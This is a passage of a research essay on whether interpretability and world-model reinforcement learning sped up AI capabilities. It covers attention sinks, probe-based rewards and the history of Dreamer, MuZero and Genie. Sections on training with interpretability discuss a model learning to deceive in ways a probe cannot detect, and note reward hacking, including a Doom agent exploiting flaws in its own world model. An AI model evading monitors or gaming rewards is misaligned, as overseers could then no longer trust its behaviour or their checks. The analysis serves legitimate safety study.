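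### Reasons to publish

Nanda also contributed an opinion to the post, agreeing that a real understanding of models would help both safety and capabilities. But he cared more about which projects people chose than about what they published, and thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that included academics excited about capabilities, and considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

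Another argument for publishing was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper makes 100 interpretability researchers 10% more productive and 10,000 capabilities researchers 0.1% more productive. Each field gains the equivalent of ten people, but only interpretability speeds up noticeably. This is a good argument if what matters is the balance between the two fields, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks any acceleration of AI is dangerous.

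A commenter on Soares's post thought he had underestimated the downsides of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter said that much of it consists of building software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

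### The 2023 forecasts and Mamba

In September 2023, Magdalena Wache wrote in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that she had thought the risk of publishing interpretability research was mostly theoretical until she read the H3 paper. She didn't expect H3 or Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer, and thought such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art, but they made her take the risk more seriously. She suggested learning from how militaries share research internally, though she remained undecided because publication does so much to advance science.

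Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but that none had lasted as models grew. He thought one more paper was weak evidence either way, since very few capabilities ideas last, but that a rare success could matter a lot.

Mamba came out less than three months later and made Chan less confident of this. Wache's forecast has held up for models that use no attention, but hybrid models have spread further than it suggested.

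Another commenter on Wache's post complained that many more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment. They blamed research into how transformers work in general, saying that most of its easy discoveries will be about capabilities. They recommended studying models' values instead, so that any useful result would probably help alignment. Someone else objected that exploratory research aims at a full understanding of models, so judging it by whether it solves a particular problem today is unfair. The first commenter's advice still seems sensible for researchers who can choose either kind of research, but they may not know in advance which discoveries a safety method will need.

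### Attention sinks

Researchers outside AI safety also look inside models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined a way to process long texts with less memory, in which a developer keeps the stored keys and values of recent tokens and deletes the older ones. Deleting those of the first few tokens made the models' predictions extremely bad. When the researchers examined where the models' attention went, they found that many heads directed much of it to those first tokens, whatever the tokens meant. They called these tokens *attention sinks*.

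Sinks arise from the way a head turns its scores into weights. If zᵢ measures how well token i matches the head's query, the token's weight is given by a function called softmax:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The attention weights always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. If ten tokens all score 0, each gets 10% of the attention, and the head copies a mixture of irrelevant information. If the first token scores 4 instead, it gets 54.6/(54.6 + 9), or 86%, because e⁴ is about 54.6. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token also has an unusually small value vector, so attending to it adds very little to the output and in effect switches the head off. The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it.

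The same example shows why deleting the first token does so much damage. The sum in the denominator falls from 63.6 to 9, so the weight of each remaining token rises from 1.6% to 11%. A head that added little information now adds seven times as much, all of it irrelevant. The researchers' remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens in memory along with the recent ones, which restores the quality of the predictions.

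Other researchers gave models a proper off switch, so that they would not need to use a token for this. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller, who added a constant to the denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released with open weights in 2025, use a number s that each head learns during training:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention that goes to s, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. If s is 4 and ten tokens score 0, they get only 15% of the attention between them. If one of them scores 8 instead, that token gets 98%. The head can therefore ignore a text with nothing relevant in it and still respond strongly to a good match.

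OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's proposal and StreamingLLM. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash also uses the same kind of learned number. This finding about a model's internals therefore reached a major developer's released models within two years.

It is less clear that it made those models more capable. *Affine-Scaled Attention* mentions reports that the learned number makes training more stable. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that small models with a learned key to absorb the spare attention performed about as well as ordinary ones. The gpt-oss design may also be an incomplete fix. An ordinary sink token has a value vector, which lets a head add a small fixed signal to its output, but the learned number has no value vector. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*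 (2025) suggests that gpt-oss may therefore still rely on very large activations at the first token.

### Gated attention in Qwen models

Researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models took a different approach in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They left the softmax alone and put a gate after it:

output = Y ⊙ σ(X·W)

Y is the information a head has gathered, X is the model's internal state at the current token, and W is a set of learned weights. Like Mamba's gate, σ(X·W) has values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. If the head has gathered nothing useful, the gate can reduce the head's output almost to zero, whatever the attention weights are. Models that the researchers trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks.

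The gated models also performed better, which makes this a clearer capabilities gain than the learned number in gpt-oss. The paper gives two reasons for the improvement, and only the first has much to do with attention sinks. Most of the gate's values are close to zero, so the model can filter out irrelevant information for each token. The gate also separates two matrix multiplications that would otherwise act as one, which lets each head compute more complicated functions. Researchers could have tried a gate for the second reason without knowing about attention sinks, since recurrent networks have long used gates. Alibaba later used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models.

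The history of attention sinks supports Hobbhahn and Chan's premise that understanding a model can help someone redesign it. It also suggests that safety researchers often have less influence on capabilities than critics of publishing fear. Researchers who wanted models to process long texts efficiently looked inside them to explain a failure, and found the cause themselves. If a safety researcher had found attention sinks first and not published, efficiency researchers would probably have found them soon afterwards.

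Safety researchers can also use what efficiency researchers discover. *Heads of Security* adds trainable gates to attention, including one on gpt-oss's learned sink, to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

### Using a model's features as rewards

In his 2023 contribution, Nanda named "interpretability-assisted RLHF" as a method that could easily boost both capabilities and alignment. He wanted researchers to test it, partly to see whether it would break the interpretability techniques it used. Goodfire, a company founded to apply interpretability, has since developed a method of this kind.

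In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as facts. A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, and checking them reliably takes a strong model with web search, so using these checks as rewards for reinforcement learning is expensive. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model expresses no doubt. The researchers read this information with *probes*, small networks that learn to predict something from another network's activations.

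The researchers asked a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims and another to predict which ones were false. Given one false claim and one true claim, the second probe would rate the false one as more likely to be false 94% of the time.

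When that probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, the reward is

R = legibility × relevance × probe's score

with the original Gemma judging legibility and relevance. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training cannot raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations, because the probes never see them. It has to write something different.

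The probes' rewards cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. When the researchers chose among 256 attempts at fixing a claim, they were right nearly 15 percentage points more often using the probes than using Gemma's own written grades. Gemma's activations therefore contained information that its written grades did not reflect.

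### How much the rewards improved Gemma

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from retracting or correcting false claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting these corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Without reinforcement learning, the original Gemma still produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, about half the full system's reduction, when the probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections.

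The system also missed many errors, since its probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it dealt successfully with about a third of all the false claims. The researchers graded the results with much the same Gemini set-up they had used to label the training data, which could have favoured their method, although they also checked samples by hand.

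Gemma's general ability hardly changed. Its score went from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 72.3 to 73.0 on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Without inserted corrections, the trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it had not simply learned to say less. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this looks like a safety improvement with almost no capabilities externality.

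The method could have a larger effect than this model. Prasad and colleagues present it as a way to supply rewards for tasks that can't easily be checked automatically, and suggest using it to reduce sycophancy and make code less verbose. If probes can supply the reliable rewards that DeepSeek lacked for such tasks, developers can use reinforcement learning on more kinds of work, including work unrelated to safety.

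### The objection to training on interpretability

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), co-founder Tom McGrath described the company's larger plans for training with interpretability. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to separate what the model would learn from each example into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the maths and discard the slang. McGrath compared this approach to genetic engineering and ordinary training to selective breeding.

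A LessWrong post, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether this was an example of what some safety researchers call "the Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the probe does not detect. Both earn the same reward, and afterwards the probe can no longer show which happened. One commenter argued that separating the update into labelled parts would not help, because the training pressure would move to the parts nobody understands.

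McGrath agreed that simple versions of the method fail in this way. But in the hallucination project, the probes read a frozen copy of the model, and Goodfire found that the probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. He also suggested using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and saving different, more compute-intensive ones for a final test. He admitted that if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, they might fail together. He called these solutions hypothetical and said they would need extensive testing before being used to train a frontier model.

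The hallucination result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about deception. Prasad and colleagues concluded that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe in this case, and acknowledged that more training might change that. A model that gains something by deceiving people has a stronger incentive to evade the probe than one that merely gets facts wrong.

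A Google DeepMind researcher defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), arguing that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour and that nobody yet knows whether measures based on a model's internals are worse. The researcher was more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, because the model might eventually stop representing the concept in any form that a probe could read. In the comments, the researcher added that the reward model in RLHF is "basically just a probe" on a network's last layer. The comparison makes Goodfire's method seem less unusual, but it also suggests that the method could suffer from reward hacking, as RLHF does.

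One critic replied that AI companies would use any method that improved their products unless someone had already shown that it hid problems, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The researcher answered that tests for hidden problems would be easy to run, and that other people could run them even if Goodfire did not. Testing the method on small models is inexpensive, but it protects people only if companies wait for the results before using it.

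### Interpretability and frontier models

Goodfire said in *Our Series B*, its February 2026 funding announcement, that it had halved a language model's hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training". Investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The investors evidently expect interpretability to be worth a lot, but the published hallucination result is for a small open model well behind the frontier.

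In a LessWrong discussion in October 2024, one commenter said that no one had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, but that it would probably start to help as it improved. Another replied that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had influenced the way many people think about neural networks. They compared his influence to that of a good algebra textbook, which improves research even though no one can say which results depended on it. The first commenter asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed researchers' intuitions about capabilities.

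Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had already disagreed about Olah's influence. One proposed asking leading machine learning researchers what an engineer should read, and expected some of Olah's work to be in the top ten. Another thought the list would be full of advice about debugging and software libraries. Unlike citations, such a survey would at least measure whether engineers find the work useful.

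The denial fits the published evidence so far. Mamba is still the best candidate for a major contribution from interpretability, and its designers might well have developed it without the research on induction heads. But companies do not publish everything they learn from their own models, so outsiders could miss a contribution. Soares's prediction is harder to judge, because he expected the danger only once interpretability was good enough to improve safety substantially.

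### Deciding what to withhold

In 2023, Olah explained on LessWrong how Anthropic decides what to publish. The company weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and does not regard any area of research as automatically safe. Difficult cases go through a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how often the company holds something back or whether its judgements have been good.

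Anthropic also has commercial reasons to work on interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that the company would try to use it to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law requires an explanation, so a model that nobody can interpret can't be used for them. Amodei also urged competitors to invest in interpretability and called for many more academics to join the field. He worried more about the research arriving too late than about it helping the wrong people.

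Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had disagreed about whether such commercial interests affect Anthropic's interpretability team. One suspected that researchers naturally want to impress their colleagues, who are most excited by work that improves the company's models. Another thought the team was almost completely free to choose its research. Amodei's essay shows that Anthropic hopes to profit from interpretability, but not that the company tells the team what to study.

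MIRI went further than Anthropic and made nondisclosure its default because of concerns about advancing capabilities. In *What just happened?*, Ngo praises this policy as an example of integrity. He also praises the independent researcher Janus, who knew more than a year before it became widely known that models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning. As Ngo understands it, Janus avoided publicising the technique widely for fear of speeding up AI. Other people later discovered it independently of Janus, so this restraint could only delay its spread.

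Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, described the drawbacks of such restraint in a comment on Ngo's essay. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models space to write down their thoughts, as people do on paper, and building software around them so they could act as agents. The group thought both ideas would obviously advance capabilities, so it neither published nor pursued them. Both later became central to AI development. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit wrote. He thought if the group had worked on these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has improved since the start of 2026.

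Ngo replied that groups that do give credit for restraint will be more effective in the long run. Another commenter suggested that researchers could post a *hash* of a dangerous idea, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. If they later released the text, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that they had written it by the time they posted the hash. Someone who had considered this answered that it would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, to prove that the idea was good. Most of the work in a capabilities advance also lies in making the idea succeed, and a hash can only show that a person had the idea.

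Another commenter thought it would be easier to penalise people for harmful work than to reward them for holding back, because anyone can claim to have held something back. But a fair penalty would depend on how much harm the work did, and people still disagree about that even for RLHF.

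## Reinforcement learning with a world model: how it works and where it came from

The researchers who developed RLHF and those who studied induction heads said at the time that they were working on safety. It is much less clear that anyone developed reinforcement learning with a *world model* for safety reasons. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and an agent can use the predictions to practise or plan.

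Without a world model, an agent learns only from what happens when it acts, which can take an enormous amount of experience. R2D2, one of the best Atari agents of 2019, learned from 37.5 billion frames, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). That is about 20 years of play at the games' normal speed. A computer can run many copies of a game at once, but a robot has to practise in real time and may break things. If the agent also learns how its environment behaves, it can practise on predicted experience, which requires only computing. However, it will also learn from any mistakes in the predictions.

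### Practising in a predicted maze

Richard Sutton introduced a simple version called Dyna in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he tested it on a maze of six by nine squares. The agent knew nothing about the layout, received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then went back to the start. After each real step, it took some predicted steps in its model of the maze and learned from them just as it did from real ones.

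For every step from a square x to a square y with reward r, the agent moved its estimate of x's value closer to

r + γ·e(y)

where e(y) is its current estimate for y, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The square next to the goal becomes valuable first, then the square before that. An agent with no predicted steps had still learned only the last move halfway through its second trip. With 100 predicted steps for each real one, the agent had by then worked out which way to go from much of the maze, and it generally took the shortest path by its fourth trip.

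Sutton also changed the maze after the agents had learned it. When he blocked the usual path and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna stayed stuck, while two others found the new path after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut instead, only one version found it. That version received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried recently. The other agents still had models of the old maze, so they did not look for a better route.

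Sutton wanted to speed up trial-and-error learning and combine it with planning. Schmidhuber addressed a different problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, a paper from the same 1990 conference. He wanted an agent to learn when its current input lacked some of the information it needed, and when the consequences of an action came later. One network chose actions and another predicted the inputs that would follow, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals. By working backwards through the second network, the system could calculate how to change the first to reduce the predicted pain.

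In one experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without being told how fast either was moving. At first it failed after about 25 steps on average, but within a few hundred attempts it sometimes lasted more than 1,000. It did best with the exact equations of motion in place of a learned model. Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding an agent for finding situations that its model predicted badly, which he called "adaptive curiosity".

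At the same conference, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) presented another way to plan with a learned model in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* and applied it to robotics. Three groups were working on versions of the idea that year, so it would almost certainly have developed without any one of them.

### An agent that cheated its own model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) returned to the idea with modern neural networks. Large networks were hard to train with reinforcement learning because a score at the end of a game gives little information about which of millions of weights to change. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore put nearly all the weights into a world model, which could learn by predicting what comes next, a task that provides much more feedback. Only a tiny controller had to learn from the score.

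For a car-racing game, a vision network with about 4.3 million weights compressed each image into 32 numbers, a memory network predicted the 32 numbers for the next image, and a controller with 867 weights steered. The system averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks. A score of 900 counted as solving the game, and no earlier method was known to have reached it. With only the compressed image as input, the controller averaged 632. The controller still trained in the real game, so the world model helped by giving it more useful inputs.

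In a second experiment, the controller practised entirely on predictions. The task, based on the video game *Doom*, was to survive for up to 2,100 time steps while monsters threw fireballs. At first, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made their fireballs disappear. These tricks did not work in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to make the predictions more random, so that the agent could not rely on them.

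| Temperature of the predictions | Average survival in the predicted game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the predicted game had learned nothing useful. This is the same weakness as reward hacking in RLHF, but it was easier to detect because the researchers could run the agents in the real game.

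Ha and Schmidhuber said their work distilled ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it an explicit homage to Schmidhuber's 1990 work and concludes that the new part is the toolkit.

### The Dreamer loop

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and others began in 2019, is the best-known current family of world-model agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It has a world model, an *actor* (the policy) and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

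The agent first acts in the real environment and stores what happens. The world model then learns from these recordings, using

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

where x is the image, a is the action and "~" means "drawn at random from". The memory h summarises everything up to the present. The code z is a compact description of the current image, and ẑ is the model's guess at that code before it has seen the image. The last line predicts the reward. Training brings the guess ẑ closer to the real code z. A further network has to reconstruct the image from h and z, which stops the model from making its codes easy to predict by leaving out most of the information.

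Once the guesses are good, the agent can practise without images. It starts from a situation in its recordings, and the actor chooses an action. The world model updates h, draws a ẑ to use in place of z, and predicts the reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps. Hafner and colleagues call the result an imagined trajectory. Most tasks take far longer than 16 steps, so the critic estimates the reward still to come. For a sequence of three steps, the estimated return is

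R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·v

where v is the critic's estimate for the last situation.

Suppose an agent in the game Minecraft can chop down another tree or make a pickaxe, and γ is 0.9. Chopping the tree brings a reward of 1 immediately and nothing for the next two steps, and the critic values the resulting situation at 2. The return is 1 + 0.729 × 2, or about 2.5. Making the pickaxe brings nothing for two steps and then a reward of 1, but it leaves the agent ready to mine, which the critic values at 5. The return is 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5. Without the critic's values, chopping the tree would have the slightly higher return, 1 compared with 0.81.

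If the critic had predicted a return of 3.5 from the starting point, training makes the pickaxe more likely and the tree less likely. DreamerV3 uses a γ of 0.997, so the critic's estimate keeps about 95% of its weight even after 16 steps. DreamerV3 also combines estimates from sequences of different lengths.

The actor then returns to the real environment, where it chooses actions without looking ahead, and the new recordings improve the world model. The loop has to continue because a better agent reaches places that the earlier recordings don't cover. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons throughout training for much the same reason.

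Hafner and colleagues wanted an algorithm that people could apply to new problems without weeks of adjustment by experts. Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 did better than a wide range of specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It also clearly beat PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. When the researchers switched off parts of the training signal, they found DreamerV3 relied mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs and much less on predicting rewards. This suggested that a world model could learn a lot from recordings with no rewards in them. However, reconstruction may not be essential, as *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a version that does without it.

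### MuZero plans before each move

DeepMind's MuZero uses its world model while playing. An earlier program, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves, but it needed the rules of the game to work out where each move would lead. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted to use this kind of planning where nobody can supply the rules, and gave robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as examples.

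MuZero turns what it has observed into an internal state s⁰, then predicts the effect of each possible action a:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function g gives the reward and the next state, and f gives p, a quick guess at which actions are promising, and v, the expected value of the state. MuZero learns to predict only the reward, the value and the choice of action, so its states, unlike Dreamer's, do not have to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. Its model can therefore ignore a moving background that has no effect on the score.

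To choose a move, MuZero follows promising actions through the predicted states until it reaches a state it has not examined. It estimates that state's value and uses the estimate to update the values of the actions that led there. It does this 800 times before each move in board games and 50 times in Atari games, then usually plays the action it has explored most. During training, the policy p learns to match the results of the search, so later searches start from better guesses.

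Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat R2D2 in 42 of 57 Atari games. Search mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation per move, which suggests that its quick guesses already captured most of the benefit of searching. DreamerV3 later outperformed MuZero on Atari with much less computation and no search.

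### Diamonds with and without live practice

To collect a diamond in Minecraft, a player must obtain a series of 12 items, such as wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe, in a newly generated world. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Earlier agents had succeeded only with human recordings or a designed sequence of lessons. OpenAI's VPT, for example, learned from human play and then practised on 720 graphics chips for nine days. DreamerV3 practised in the game for nine days on one chip, without human examples.

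In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) then trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to do the task without any live practice. It first learned to predict what happens in recordings of people playing, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 smaller tasks. Finally, it practised on its own predictions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the policy it had learned by imitation, much like the penalty in RLHF.

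| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own play, about 58 days of game time | 2,541 hours of human play, about 106 days |
| Live practice | Throughout training | None |
| Controls | Simplified, with easier block-breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Diamonds | Every trained agent found at least one during training | Found in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games |

The two results in the last row measure different things. An agent counts as having found a diamond if it succeeds just once in 58 days, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 completes the task only occasionally. Dreamer 4 succeeded in seven games out of 1,000 (0.7%), which shows that the task is possible but is well short of reliable play.

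The earlier steps are better evidence that practice on predictions helps. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent built from Google's Gemma 3 and trained only to imitate the players. VPT's version without live practice had learned from about a hundred times as much video as Dreamer 4, but it made sticks in only 53% of games and rarely got further. Part of Dreamer 4's advantage came from its world model, which was a better starting point for imitation than Gemma 3. Practice on predictions raised its success rates further, especially for the harder items.

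The researchers also asked a person to play inside several world models, as if each were the game. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier one, which would generate large structures when the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model could still use only the last 9.6 seconds of play to generate what came next.

The most important result for robots is that the model needed few recordings of actions. When the researchers supplied key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had them for every hour. Such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video, so a future model might learn most of what it knows from web videos. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on recordings of a robot arm. People could then steer the arm in the model's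 predictions to pick up objects or turn over a bowl, but the researchers did not train a physical robot this way.

### Genie and simulated worlds

Dreamer learns a model of the environment it has to act in, while Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many different environments for a person or a separate agent to explore. The first Genie, from early 2024, learned from video without a record of the players' actions, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said that a lack of varied training environments had held back general agents that act in a physical or simulated world.

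In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they could provide unlimited environments for training. The Genie 3 model was the first in its series to respond in real time, at 24 frames a second. To test it, DeepMind gave SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, goals to pursue in worlds that Genie 3 generated. This showed that an agent could act in such worlds, but did not test the harder question of whether practising there makes it better elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues, also at DeepMind, wrote that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their value for training.

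Companies have started to use the models anyway. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) describes a simulator that Waymo built on Genie 3 to train its driving system on rare events, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

DeepMind released a research preview of Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) say the model's improvements include sound, better physics and more natural human movement. In a Chinese news report, *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, 喻 (2026) says that scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as before. DeepMind originally said Genie 3 could stay consistent for a few minutes but had only about one minute of visual memory, so the comparison probably refers to visual memory.

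In one demonstration, Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon split an instruction into steps, and Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot carrying them out in a board game. The robot was simulated, so this is weaker evidence than a real robot learning the task would be. 喻 also reports that details still drift as a simulation goes on, and that DeepMind does not yet know what form a finished product would take. Investors seem less hesitant, and in September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, a company that generates three-dimensional worlds, for about $8.2 billion in shares.

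### Safety in the stated motives

None of the papers on Dyna, Schmidhuber's early system, the 2018 agents, MuZero or DreamerV3 gives AI safety as a motive in its introduction. The goals were faster learning, larger networks, planning without known rules, and algorithms that need less adjustment.

Dreamer 4 is a partial exception. Its abstract says that learning by live interaction can be "unsafe and slow" in applications such as robotics, and its introduction repeats the point about partly trained robots. The concern is accidents during training, as in Knox and Stone's example of a car that should not learn by crashing. It also came late, about six years after Hafner began developing Dreamer and 35 years after Sutton published Dyna.

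The Genie announcements mention safety in other ways. In 2024, DeepMind described games as a good place to "safely test and advance AI capabilities". Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggested using Genie 3 to find agents' weaknesses as well as to train them, and discussed the risks of Genie itself. Finding weaknesses could help prevent harm, but they presented it as one possible use of a system meant mainly to train more capable agents.

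World-model researchers had some contact with the people who developed RLHF. Hafner and colleagues thanked John Schulman for discussions about DreamerV3, and Karl Cobbe, who later worked on process supervision, for sharing results from other algorithms. Both were experts in reinforcement learning, which is enough to explain their help.

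## Whether world-model reinforcement learning counts as safety work

Several safety researchers think world models could make AI safer. An agent with a world model can predict what a dangerous action would do without taking it. People may also be able to see what the agent expects a plan to do before it carries the plan out. These are good reasons to use world models in safety work, even though the models did not come out of safety research.

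### Asking people about imagined behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers that a state is dangerous by entering it. Human feedback doesn't prevent this if people can only judge clips of what the agent has already done. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST, a method in which people judge predicted behaviour instead. They wanted to align agents with their users' objectives, so the work was motivated by safety. Jan Leike and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2017 human feedback paper.

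ReQueST first trains a world model on recordings, which in these experiments came mostly from agents acting at random. It then uses the world model to generate sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks, the reward model, learns to predict the labels, and their average prediction is the reward. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts acting in the real environment, using the world model to plan.

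To choose a sequence τ to show the user, ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J estimates how informative the user's answer would be, p is the probability that the world model gives to the sequence, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose an ordinary sequence has J = 2 and log p = −1, and a bizarre one has J = 5 and log p = −10. With λ at 0, ReQueST shows the user the bizarre one. With λ at 1, the totals are 1 and −5, so it shows the ordinary one.

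Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. The first favours sequences on which the networks disagree, and the second favours sequences unlike those the user has already labelled. The third favours sequences with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model overrates some bad behaviour, these sequences are likely to show it, and the user can correct the error before a real agent exploits it. The fourth favours sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which gives the user examples of dangerous behaviour that a real agent might rarely produce.

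In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. When the researchers asked only about real behaviour, the reward model recognised none of the unsafe positions and the agent failed 75% of the time.

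The setup made it easy for ReQueST to outperform the alternatives. The researchers had arranged the task so that real behaviour in training would rarely reach the trap, and they set λ to 0, which let ReQueST ask about any position on the map. They also used programs that knew the right answers in place of human users. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in a car-racing game, but there it worked best when the imagined sequences were realistic.

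### Apples, cliffs and tampering

Collecting random behaviour for the world model can itself cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues suggested using recordings of careful experts instead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, again including Legg and Leike, tried something similar with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022).

The agent had to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the world model learned from their recordings. Contractors spent another ten hours rating the predicted clips by drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment was.

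To choose its actions, the finished agent predicted the results of 128 random sequences of 100 actions each. It carried out the first 50 actions of the best sequence and then planned again.

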